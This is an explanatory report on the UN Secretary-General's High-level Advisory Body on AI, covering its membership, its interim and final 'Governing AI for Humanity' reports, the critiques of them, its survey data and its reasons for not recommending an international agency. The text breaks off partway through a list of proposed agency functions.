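# The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and its report "Governing AI for Humanity"

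## How the Advisory Body was set up and what its interim report said, 2023

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. Its 39 members were experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. They had no power to make rules or create institutions. The group published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and a final report with seven recommendations, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

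Those powers belong to the UN's 193 Member States. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat, and can make proposals and convene experts without a vote. Only Member States can approve the UN's regular budget, create a standing body that answers to them, or agree on rules for countries. They do much of this in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are non-binding recommendations, and treaties bind only the states that join them. The Security Council can also bind states on matters of peace and security, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Guterres could therefore set up an advisory group on his own authority, but most of what it might propose would need governments to agree.

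Many governments were already working on AI outside the UN, but the UN could add a forum in which every country had a seat. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, China had issued interim rules for AI services, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was drafting a treaty. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, had started its Hiroshima Process, and the OECD, a wider group of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in 2019. President Biden signed an executive order on AI four days after the Advisory Body's launch, and Britain opened an AI safety summit two days after that. Within the UN system, the education and culture agency UNESCO had adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

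### Selection and launch

Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on technology. That body would have been made up of Member States, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. The group he convened in 2023 was instead made up of individuals who represented only themselves. This made it quick to assemble, but it also meant that no government had committed itself to the results.

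The UN opened a public call for nominations in August 2023, with a deadline of 31 August. Twenty-eight civil society organisations objected in a letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that three weeks was too short for their networks to choose joint candidates and that the UN had not explained how it would judge a nominee's "suitability". They asked for six more weeks, published criteria and guaranteed seats, since the call's wording was only that the experts "may include" people from civil society. The UN's page, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, still lists 31 August as the closing date, so the UN did not grant the extension. Civil society did get seats, however. The UN human rights office helped run the selection, and the members chosen included well-known human rights activists, according to the project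 document for the group's funding, the Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

UN sources differ on the number of nominations. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) and the Advisory Body's own slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, both give more than 1,800, from 128 countries. The web page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives "over 2,000", with no count of countries. The lower figure is safer because two documents link it to the public call. The higher one may include names that governments put forward separately, which the rules allowed, but that is a guess.

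Guterres announced the members on 26 October 2023. In his *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development aims that Member States set for 2030. The advice was meant to inform negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that Member States planned to adopt at a summit in September 2024.

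### The terms of reference

The formal mandate appears as an annex to the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). It provides for 38 members and a member secretary, all serving in their personal capacity for an extendable one-year term. Two co-chairs would lead the body, and its executive committee would include every stakeholder group. A small, donor-funded secretariat would be based in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

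The mandate called for two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to be a high-level analysis of options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could set out in detail the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. Guterres therefore explicitly allowed the group to propose an agency but did not require it to. But the mandate also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect current UN structures", along with national, regional and industry prerogatives. A new agency would have been hard to reconcile with these conditions. In the final report, the members decided against recommending one for the time being.

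### Who the members were

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University, were the rapporteurs. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival; Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation known for auditing AI training data sets; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology.

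The UN's list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), names 39 people and gives a post and country for each, except that Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, has no country beside his name. Of the other 38, fifteen worked mainly at universities or research institutes. Nine held public posts, counting a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and an official of Mexico's Supreme Court. Six came from foundations and civil society and five from technology companies. The remaining three were a manager at an Israeli health service, a self-described digital anthropologist and Bremmer. By UN regional group, 14 of the 38 came from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States, 11 from Asia and the Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Twenty of the 39 were women.

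The regional balance looks different if members are grouped by employer instead of country. Manyika is counted under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton under New Zealand, so the three members counted as American do not include these executives from three leading American AI companies.

The members from technology companies drew attention at once, with Gizmodo running the headline *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI Is*. The UN's standing answer, repeated in both reports, was that members served in their personal capacity. This stops members from speaking for their employers, but it doesn't change what those employers stand to gain or lose. The interim report says that international governance efforts should prevent conflicts of interest, yet the body's own terms of reference have no rule on them. The same worry applies to the officials,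 some of whom worked for governments with large AI ambitions. The practical case for including both groups is that companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, and governments would have to act on the advice.

The advisory body's first project budget was small, at $357,581, and about 70 per cent of it was for travel. The largest allotment was for flying members to New York for a two-day meeting in December 2023, and about $63,000 went to help with drafting the interim report. The Digital Cooperation Fund later listed twelve donors, including Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, with $8.2 million in commitments by April 2025 across all its projects. No technology company is on the list. Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates each also had an official or legislator on the advisory body. In the project's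 risk register, UN staff rated the reputational risk of money from sources "not aligned with UN values" as very high and promised to vet unfamiliar donors.

### The interim report

The members first met online on 27 October 2023 and published the interim report eight weeks later. The report represents a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point. The members agreed that AI has a "global governance deficit". They described a situation in which a few companies in a few countries control the data, the talent and the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, while the harms spread unevenly and most of the world has no say.

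The interim report sets out five guiding principles. AI governance should be inclusive, so that all countries can take part and benefit from the technology. It should serve the public interest. It should develop in step with data governance and encourage "data commons", shared pools of data for purposes such as public health or climate research. It should be universal and networked, with companies, researchers and civil society working alongside governments. It should be based on the UN Charter, international human rights law and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

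Most of this is general, but two passages are firmer. Under the public interest principle, the Advisory Body rejected reliance on self-regulation and wrote that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed". Under the principle of universal and networked governance, it called for "a new organizational structure" to take on new coordinating and supervisory functions. Neither passage proposes a world regulator. States would enforce the binding norms, and the members wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a need for enforcement at the global level. They also declined to propose a single institutional model yet, choosing to settle what work was needed before looking for an institution to do it.

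The interim report divides the work into seven functions, which the members arranged by "institutional hardness". They did not define the term, but the scale runs from soft functions, such as assessing the science, to hard ones, such as enforcing binding rules. The times below come from the report's list of 15 narrower tasks, grouped under the functions the text assigns them to.

| Function, softest first | Example or model | Estimated time to set up |
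|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Expert reviews about every six months, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) but more frequent | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules compatible and ground them in international norms | A global framework, endorsed at the UN, that could spread human rights impact assessments | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | A network of the new national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
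| 4. Help countries develop and use AI | Standards for data labelling and testing, so that start-ups can work across borders | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, compute, data and open-source models | Pooled research on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | Reporting like that on nuclear safety and disease outbreaks | 36 months |
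| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | State reporting like the UN's periodic review of each country's human rights record | 24–36 months |

The interim report is boldest on the harder functions, which are also the slower ones. For instance, the emergency response task includes "off-switches" that countries would develop and maintain together. The members did not explain who would hold such a switch or what it would turn off. They invited comments until 31 March 2024.

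### Kaye's critique and the final report's answers

David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, gave one of the closest early readings in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). He found many of the report's insights "exciting to read in a UN document" and praised its attention to people outside the powerful capitals. But he objected that its proposed remedies did not fit the problems it identified.

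The interim report blames concentrated power but recommends interoperability, meaning national rules that fit together well enough for AI systems and companies to work across borders. Kaye asked why a legislator in one country should match the rules of another that has different ideas about data protection, and what this would achieve "apart from predictability for multinational corporations". Varied rules might serve countries better. The final report added reasons that the interim report lacked. It said common ground would help to avert regulatory races to the bottom, reduce friction across borders, and make it easier to deal with incidents that involve several jurisdictions. Avoiding races to the bottom does answer Kaye's question, since a powerful company gains from being able to choose the laxest country. Reducing friction is much the same benefit to multinationals that Kaye suspected.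 Neither reason shows how compatible rules would spread power more widely, and the final report relies on its proposals to share compute, data and training for that.

Kaye also noticed that the interim report never mentions the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, despite including a guiding principle about human rights law. The omission is even stranger because the office had helped select the members. The final report does name the office in notes on which UN bodies could contribute to a policy dialogue, in a chart of UN documents relevant to AI, and among the agencies that could lend staff to a proposed AI office. The members also wrote that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance, and they cited the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which Kaye had pointed out were missing from the interim report. But they did not give the human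 rights office the central role he had wanted.

Kaye got less of what he wanted on competition policy. He found it "puzzling" that a report about concentrated power did not consider antitrust law, the most direct legal tool against it. The final report suggests antitrust as a possible topic for policy workshops and otherwise leaves it to national and regional authorities. A practical reason is that the UN has no power to break up a company or block a merger. But the members could have recommended that authorities with these powers cooperate, and none of the seven recommendations does so.

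Kaye's other concern was AI's environmental impact. He wrote that the subject makes only "a late appearance" in the interim report, in the function on standards. That is slightly unfair, because an early box on climate change also mentions AI's use of energy and water, but he was right that the members did not pursue it. In the final report, they gave the environment its own category of risk, covering energy, water and rare minerals, and proposed climate impact as a subject for international dialogue. However, the text of the seven recommendations does not include the interim report's suggestion of global standards for tracking AI's electricity and water consumption.

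The United States government objected from the opposite side. In written feedback to the UN AI Advisory Body in 2024, it called any proposal for new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature" and preferred to strengthen existing agencies, with the Food and Agriculture Organization covering AI in food security and the World Meteorological Organization covering AI in weather forecasting. It objected in particular to a panel like the IPCC. It argued that climate scientists had shared a good deal of evidence before the IPCC began, whereas AI researchers disagree even about what counts as evidence, so a panel's "consensus" would only reflect who was on it. This is a serious objection to a panel that must reach a single view. It has less force against one that reports where experts agree and disagree, which is closer to what the Advisory Body later recommended.

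## The final report's diagnosis and seven recommendations, 2024

In the first half of 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body consulted widely outside its membership. By its own count, it held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of single subjects, with more than 500 participants. An annex lists 19 sessions, on 15 subjects ranging from agriculture to faith. The body also received over 250 written submissions. Its members met in person in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in May.

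Like the interim report, the final report of 19 September 2024 represents a "majority consensus". The members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning not unanimous. They did not record who disagreed about what, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation had 38 supporters or 20.

### Three gaps and a count of 118 countries

The members divided the "global governance deficit" from their interim report into three gaps. Most countries have no part in the main international agreements on AI (the representation gap). Those agreements, and the many UN agencies that work on AI, do not fit together well (the coordination gap). Governments often lack the means to turn commitments into results, or face too little pressure to do so (the implementation gap).

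As its main evidence for the representation gap, the Advisory Body counted how many of the 193 Member States had taken part in a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 in none. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a group of large economies (both 2019); the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–24); a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a research forum of 28 countries and the EU; a G7 ministers' statement (2023); and declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

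| UN regional group | Member States | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of sample. The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample included a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have scored seven.

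The figure of 118 countries party to none of the seven initiatives leaves out the UN's own instruments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted one of those resolutions unanimously, so counting it as an eighth initiative would arguably have reduced the figure to zero. The members had a fair reason to exclude it, since they wanted to know who had a place in the groups outside the UN, and a resolution does not give anyone a regular forum. But the United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), did not mention the exclusion and stated that 118 countries "are missing entirely" from seven prominent initiatives.

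The members also excluded regional agreements, and they did not count a country as taking part in an initiative it had joined only through the European Union or the African Union. These exclusions may make African countries look less involved than they are, but the members did not publish a count that included them.

Signing a declaration is also a weak measure of influence, and not signing one doesn't prove exclusion. According to the UN AI Advisory Body's slides, the 118 include nine of the top 60 countries in a ranking of AI capacity. The other 109 are outside the top 60, so many of them may have stayed away, or received no invitation, because they had little AI industry. The members answered that AI will affect these countries anyway. They acknowledged that several of the initiatives accept new adherents, but doubted that this would widen representation fast enough. The regional pattern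 is more reliable than the total of 118. Choosing other non-UN initiatives would change the total, but few selections would show higher participation in Africa than in western Europe.

For the coordination gap, the Advisory Body drew on a UN survey of its own agencies. The survey found 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, such as human rights treaties, of which 23 were binding. Another 29 documents dealt specifically with AI, but none was binding. The UN therefore already had plenty of law relevant to AI, but someone would have to work out how it applies. The report gave less evidence on implementation, mostly about what poorer countries lack, including a dedicated international fund for AI.

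### The scientific panel

The members' first recommendation was an international scientific panel on AI. They worried that companies with expensive laboratories knew much more about the technology than governments did, and that hype made the public evidence hard to judge. The panel would run for an initial three to five years and have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines and regions, serving as volunteers in their personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates and individuals could put themselves forward, as they had for the Advisory Body.

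The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where they need more research. It would also publish a quarterly digest on how AI could help with the SDGs, in fields such as health or farming, and could issue ad hoc reports when new risks appeared. It would mainly collect and explain existing research and would not necessarily do its own.

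The Advisory Body named several models for its proposed panel, including the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, but wrote that none should be copied directly. The proposal differs most from the IPCC in the role it gives governments. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The Advisory Body wanted its panel to reach its findings independently, which makes an annual report feasible but leaves governments freer to ignore the results.

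Pouget and colleagues had advised almost the opposite three weeks earlier. Drawing on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, they argued that no single institution could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two reports. At the UN, scientists and governments would write a broad report together over several years, because the negotiation itself builds willingness to act. Outside the UN, independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN, which is close to what the Advisory Body went on to recommend, could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

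The proposed panel also might duplicate an existing report by independent scientists, the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The report overlaps only partly with the panel's proposed work, because it covers the risks of general-purpose AI but not its benefits, and leaves out narrower systems such as facial recognition. Its advisers came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. On duplication, the Advisory Body said only that the panel should partner with that report, and with research by the OECD and others, and build on them. It did not say who would cover what. Pouget and colleagues were more specific, suggesting shared staff and observer seats.

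In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise on the role of governments. An advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the panel's annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This could win political support, but it would also let a two-thirds majority soften an accurate but unwelcome finding. Later events partly support the concern about speed. The panel that Member States eventually created issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027, two years after the first full International AI Safety Report.

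The panel's independence from companies is a separate problem. The members justified the panel partly by the worry that financial interests steer AI research, yet they proposed no rule on whether company employees could sit on it. In *The United Nations has a plan to govern AI*, an article that Asia Times reprinted, Assaad (2024) pointed out that the Advisory Body, unlike the IPCC, included prominent industry figures. Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, doubted that these members had made the final report more accurate, citing the report's claim that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs". Assaad replied that engineers understand most AI systems well. That is true of many simpler systems, but the members' claim was about full control, and it was correct for large language models. Assaad's other complaint, that the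 report contains little about particular applications of AI, is fairer.

### The policy dialogue and the standards exchange

The second recommendation would give governments a regular place to discuss the panel's findings. The AI summits had not provided one, partly because the countries supporting them changed from one summit to the next. The Advisory Body noted that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement.

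The Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and the global South. One meeting might concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each meeting, and companies and civil society groups would contribute in another. Every Member State could attend, or a smaller, regionally balanced group could rotate through the more focused discussions.

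The dialogue would not make binding rules. The members called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable", because states have different interests and priorities. They hoped regular contact would make national rules more compatible and give rival governments a line of communication in a crisis. In a footnote, they suggested participants could also debate stricter measures, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can control.

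Governments would also use the dialogue to voluntarily report serious AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies. The members kept the interim report's comparison with reporting on nuclear safety and disease outbreaks. That comparison is optimistic, because a government that reports such an incident admits that its agencies struggled to cope, and the proposal offers no reward for reporting. Companies, which will often learn of an incident first, would have no duty to report either.

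The third recommendation was a standards exchange. Four large standards organisations had published three AI standards between them by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions, and there were few agreed standards for AI's energy use. Businesses told the advisory body that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The exchange would bring together standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them, and identify gaps. The UN would not write its own standards, so the exchange could identify conflicts between standards but not resolve them.

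### The capacity network, the fund and the data framework

Three recommendations were meant to spread AI's benefits. The Advisory Body wrote that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters. It conceded in a footnote that this was only a proxy for AI computing capacity, because most such clusters lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs.

The capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials and provide expertise, computing time and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs. They would also run fellowships and "sandboxes", controlled settings for testing new systems. The members imagined a "distributed-CERN", with hardware and talent spread over many countries instead of gathered in one place, as they are at the physics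 laboratory.

A global fund would help pay for this, along with shared computing for small and medium-sized models, such as one used to train farmers in their own language. Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on its board. The members said the fund would not guarantee access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to get.

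The advisory body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies. It called this estimate indicative and did not explain how it had reached it. The sum is less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The members knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run, and the lower figure would pay for only five of those. Still, even the lower figure is about six times what the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which the members used as a comparison, received in 2023, when about 16 donors gave it $57.7 million. Companies had given that fund $83,155 since 2017, which is a poor precedent for a plan that relies partly on company contributions.

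To find out what holds poorer countries back, UN staff ran a survey called the Opportunity Scan for the Advisory Body from 9 to 21 August 2024. They invited more than 1,000 experts, and 121 from 38 countries replied. Only those who reported knowledge of lower-income countries answered the questions about them, so about 70 people rated each of 13 possible barriers from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Poor infrastructure had the highest average rating, 4.46, just ahead of access to compute at 4.44. Shortages of people able to build new models, and the loss of trained people to other countries, followed closely.

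The lack of international governance and standards scored lowest, at 3.71. That is still well above the middle of the scale, but the ranking suggests that the network and the fund address more urgent needs in poorer countries than the dialogue or the standards exchange. The survey cannot support much more than this, because its respondents came largely from the networks of the UN and the Advisory Body, nearly nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and the differences among the top few barriers are too small to be meaningful. It also closed ten days before the final report was due, so it probably did more to illustrate the recommendations than to shape them.

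The global AI data framework was a response to feedback on the interim report. Readers had complained that the report did not explain how secretive and exclusive deals over training data threaten people's rights and concentrate economic power. The advisory body's members added that much of the world is missing from the data. In health care, for example, a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, produced about half of the leading data sets.

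Under the framework, a body such as the UN's commission on international trade law would start talks on common definitions and on standards for recording where training data comes from. The talks could also produce model contracts and rules for data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on the owners' terms. The framework would not create new data rights or override national data protection laws, and its results need not be binding.

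### The AI office and objections to the whole package

The last recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting directly to the Secretary-General. It would support the panel and the dialogue, help set up the other bodies, and coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI. Other UN agencies would lend it some of its staff. It would deal only with civilian AI and would have no power to inspect or punish anyone. The Advisory Body said it had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

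In its slides, the UN AI Advisory Body counted more than 275 media pieces about the launch and listed four opinion articles by its own members. Outside experts welcomed parts of the package but had doubts about the rest.

One of the two main objections in Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) is that a single office, probably in New York, could be more closed than the existing spread of UN agencies and forums, which gives civil society many ways to participate. The advisory body's members had anticipated some of this and wanted the office to reach out to civil society and work through other agencies, but they did not guarantee outsiders a formal role.

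The other objection, made by Global Partners Digital, is that the members abandoned the interim report's method of deciding on functions before institutions, and instead filled gaps in the existing patchwork and put less weight on common norms. This is only partly right, because the panel, dialogue, standards exchange, network and fund correspond quite closely to the first five functions in the interim report. But the members did cut back the two hardest functions. They reduced monitoring and emergency response to voluntary reports of incidents, and made no recommendation to enforce compliance, explaining that enforcement would first need treaty obligations, which did not exist.

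In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024), a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, called the approach "commendable" but unpersuasive. Timcke also considered it a significant error to set weapons aside. The members did urge governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in a separate box, and none of the seven recommendations covers the subject.

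Timcke's larger criticism was that shared commitments would not settle who owns the data centres, where they are and whose laws govern them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* made the same point in 2026, saying that UN documents repeatedly criticise concentrated power but avoid structural reform. Timcke overstated the case in finding no concerted effort to direct investment to the global South, since that was the fund's purpose. But the fund's stated aim was to put "a floor under the AI divide", and even with all the money the members asked for, it would help poorer countries use AI without changing who owns the largest systems.

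## How the final report judged AI risks and why it did not recommend an international agency

The Advisory Body made modest recommendations partly because its members focused on harms that particular groups of people might suffer soon. The final report ends with only a short discussion of what powers might be needed to deal with a graver danger.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The UN AI Advisory Body grouped AI risks by who or what could be harmed: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Most lists group them by type of hazard, such as cyberattacks, bias or loss of control. The members wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. They called a complete list for all time "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change too fast.

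The report used children as its worked example and said that they generate a third of all data. Starting from children's needs and drawing on the expert discussions, it listed fairly specific measures. Developers would have to assess how an AI system affects children, nobody could use children as subjects for AI experiments, and children would have a right to disengage from addictive technology. A ministry can act on these more easily than on a general instruction to reduce "risk to safety". The method also draws attention to people a technical list of hazards can miss, such as children who do not speak English.

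The drawback is that a single hazard can appear in several places on the list. Autonomous weapons appear under both individuals and society, and "nudging" appears three times under individuals alone, so it is hard to see how big either problem is or who should deal with its source. The method also works badly for dangers to everyone at once, which have no especially vulnerable group. The members' list has entries for "loss of human autonomy" and "fake friends", but none for losing control of an AI system or for human extinction. They mentioned extinction only as a fear that some people had raised in consultations.

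The members took their firmest position on weapons, where they started from the hazard itself. They wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI", on legal and moral grounds, and that a clear red line should rule out relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. They counted 120 Member States in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and backed a call by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to finish negotiating it by 2026. One member, the international lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez, used stronger language in an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*, saying that ungoverned military AI and autonomous weapons "pose existential risks to humanity".

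### The Pulse Check

The Secretary-General's technology office surveyed experts for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. The survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. Staff invited people from their own and the Advisory Body's networks, then added others whom early respondents suggested. The Advisory Body called this a "strong, balanced global sample". Respondents were split almost evenly by nationality, with 175 from the UN's Western group (western Europe and allies such as the United States) and 173 from elsewhere, but 57 per cent lived in Western-group countries. The sample was also not random, so the percentages describe these 348 people rather than AI experts in general.

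The main question was how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. They then rated 14 areas of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), including these seven:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Mean, Western group | Mean, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
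| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

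A majority of respondents were worried about every area except the last two. The survey gave "loss of human control over autonomous agents" as an example of unintended autonomous actions. Only 16 per cent of respondents were very concerned about such actions, compared with 51 per cent for information integrity.

Respondents from the Western group ranked unintended autonomous actions last of all 14 areas. Those from other countries rated them a third of a point higher, the second-widest gap in the survey. This is some evidence against the idea that only people in rich countries worry about losing control of AI. But part of the gap may reflect greater concern overall, since respondents from outside the Western group gave higher ratings in 12 of the 14 areas.

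In May 2024, these experts ranked loss of control below most other near-term worries. Their answers do not show how likely they thought it was in the longer run, or how bad they thought it would be. The question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a trend that could have surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

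The members wrote that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks. The Pulse Check is not evidence for that choice, because its questions covered only the near term.

### The case against an agency, for now

The terms of reference had allowed the members to propose an agency. According to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*, Guterres said in 2023 that he would react favourably to the idea and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The members wrote that they were not recommending an agency "currently", because governments were reluctant to pay for one, treaty obligations were needed first, and no case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement had emerged from their consultations.

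The members were probably right about governments' reluctance, given that the United States had called even a scientific panel premature. Their argument about treaties is weaker. Governments can write obligations and create the body that checks them in a single treaty, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The IAEA opened in 1957, over a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection duties. The members also found that nobody had made the case for an agency, which is odd because Guterres had asked them to consider it. Their discussion of an agency contains no cost estimate and no design detailed enough for governments to accept or reject.

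Some of the people the advisory body consulted asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate, but the members did not record how many. The members also weakened their own case for not recommending an agency by warning that, because AI systems are fast, opaque and autonomous, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They answered that regular scientific assessments and policy dialogue would keep the world from being surprised.

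Early warning helps only if there is time to act on it. The interim report estimated that the hardest functions would take two to three years to set up. The members' example of gradual progress was the control of chemical weapons, which took 94 years to get from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the ban of 1993.

### Four models for an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body compared AI with several older technologies and warned against copying any one institution. The most familiar comparison is with the IAEA, whose "grand bargain" gives countries help with peaceful nuclear energy if they accept safeguards against its use in weapons. The 182 states that have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements are subject to inspections and risk Security Council action if they don't comply. The Advisory Body objected that nuclear energy depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, while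 AI is a loose term for technology spread across industry and governments. It also expected weaponised AI to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

That is true of AI in general but less so of the most advanced systems. The members observed in a footnote that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, while the cost of advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", rises. Companies train those systems on huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find and count. The comparison with uranium no longer holds after training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

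CERN, the physics laboratory, is a model for pooling research and doesn't regulate anyone. The members borrowed from it for their network of training centres, and suggested that a future agreement on red lines could also include CERN-like sharing of resources "as part of the bargain". That is sensible, since countries with little AI of their own would otherwise have few reasons to sign. But sharing AI resources could require persuading companies to share what they sell, which CERN does not have to do.

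The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better guide to enforcement. Experts from industry and government write its safety standards, national authorities apply them, and countries can deny market access to those that fall short. As a result, an aircraft from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. The members noted that aviation is a mature technology and that civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, neither of which is true of general-purpose AI. It is also much harder for a country to keep out an AI model that people can download than to refuse to let a plane land, and a country with a small market has little leverage over a large AI company.

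The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 established in 1989 to fight money-laundering, is the comparison that least supports the members' argument. It has no treaty. Its members review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The Advisory Body praised this approach as fast and flexible. If that is right, at least some monitoring and compliance work can start without the treaty obligations that the members said had to come first. However, FATF began as a project of seven rich countries, and the final report criticises AI governance for that kind of selectivity.

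### Thresholds without a measure or a judge

The members named developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, signs of "superintelligence", and the deployment of systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state. They said existing systems did not show signs of superintelligence.

They suggested six functions for a future agency:

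- develop and promote safety standards and norms;
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
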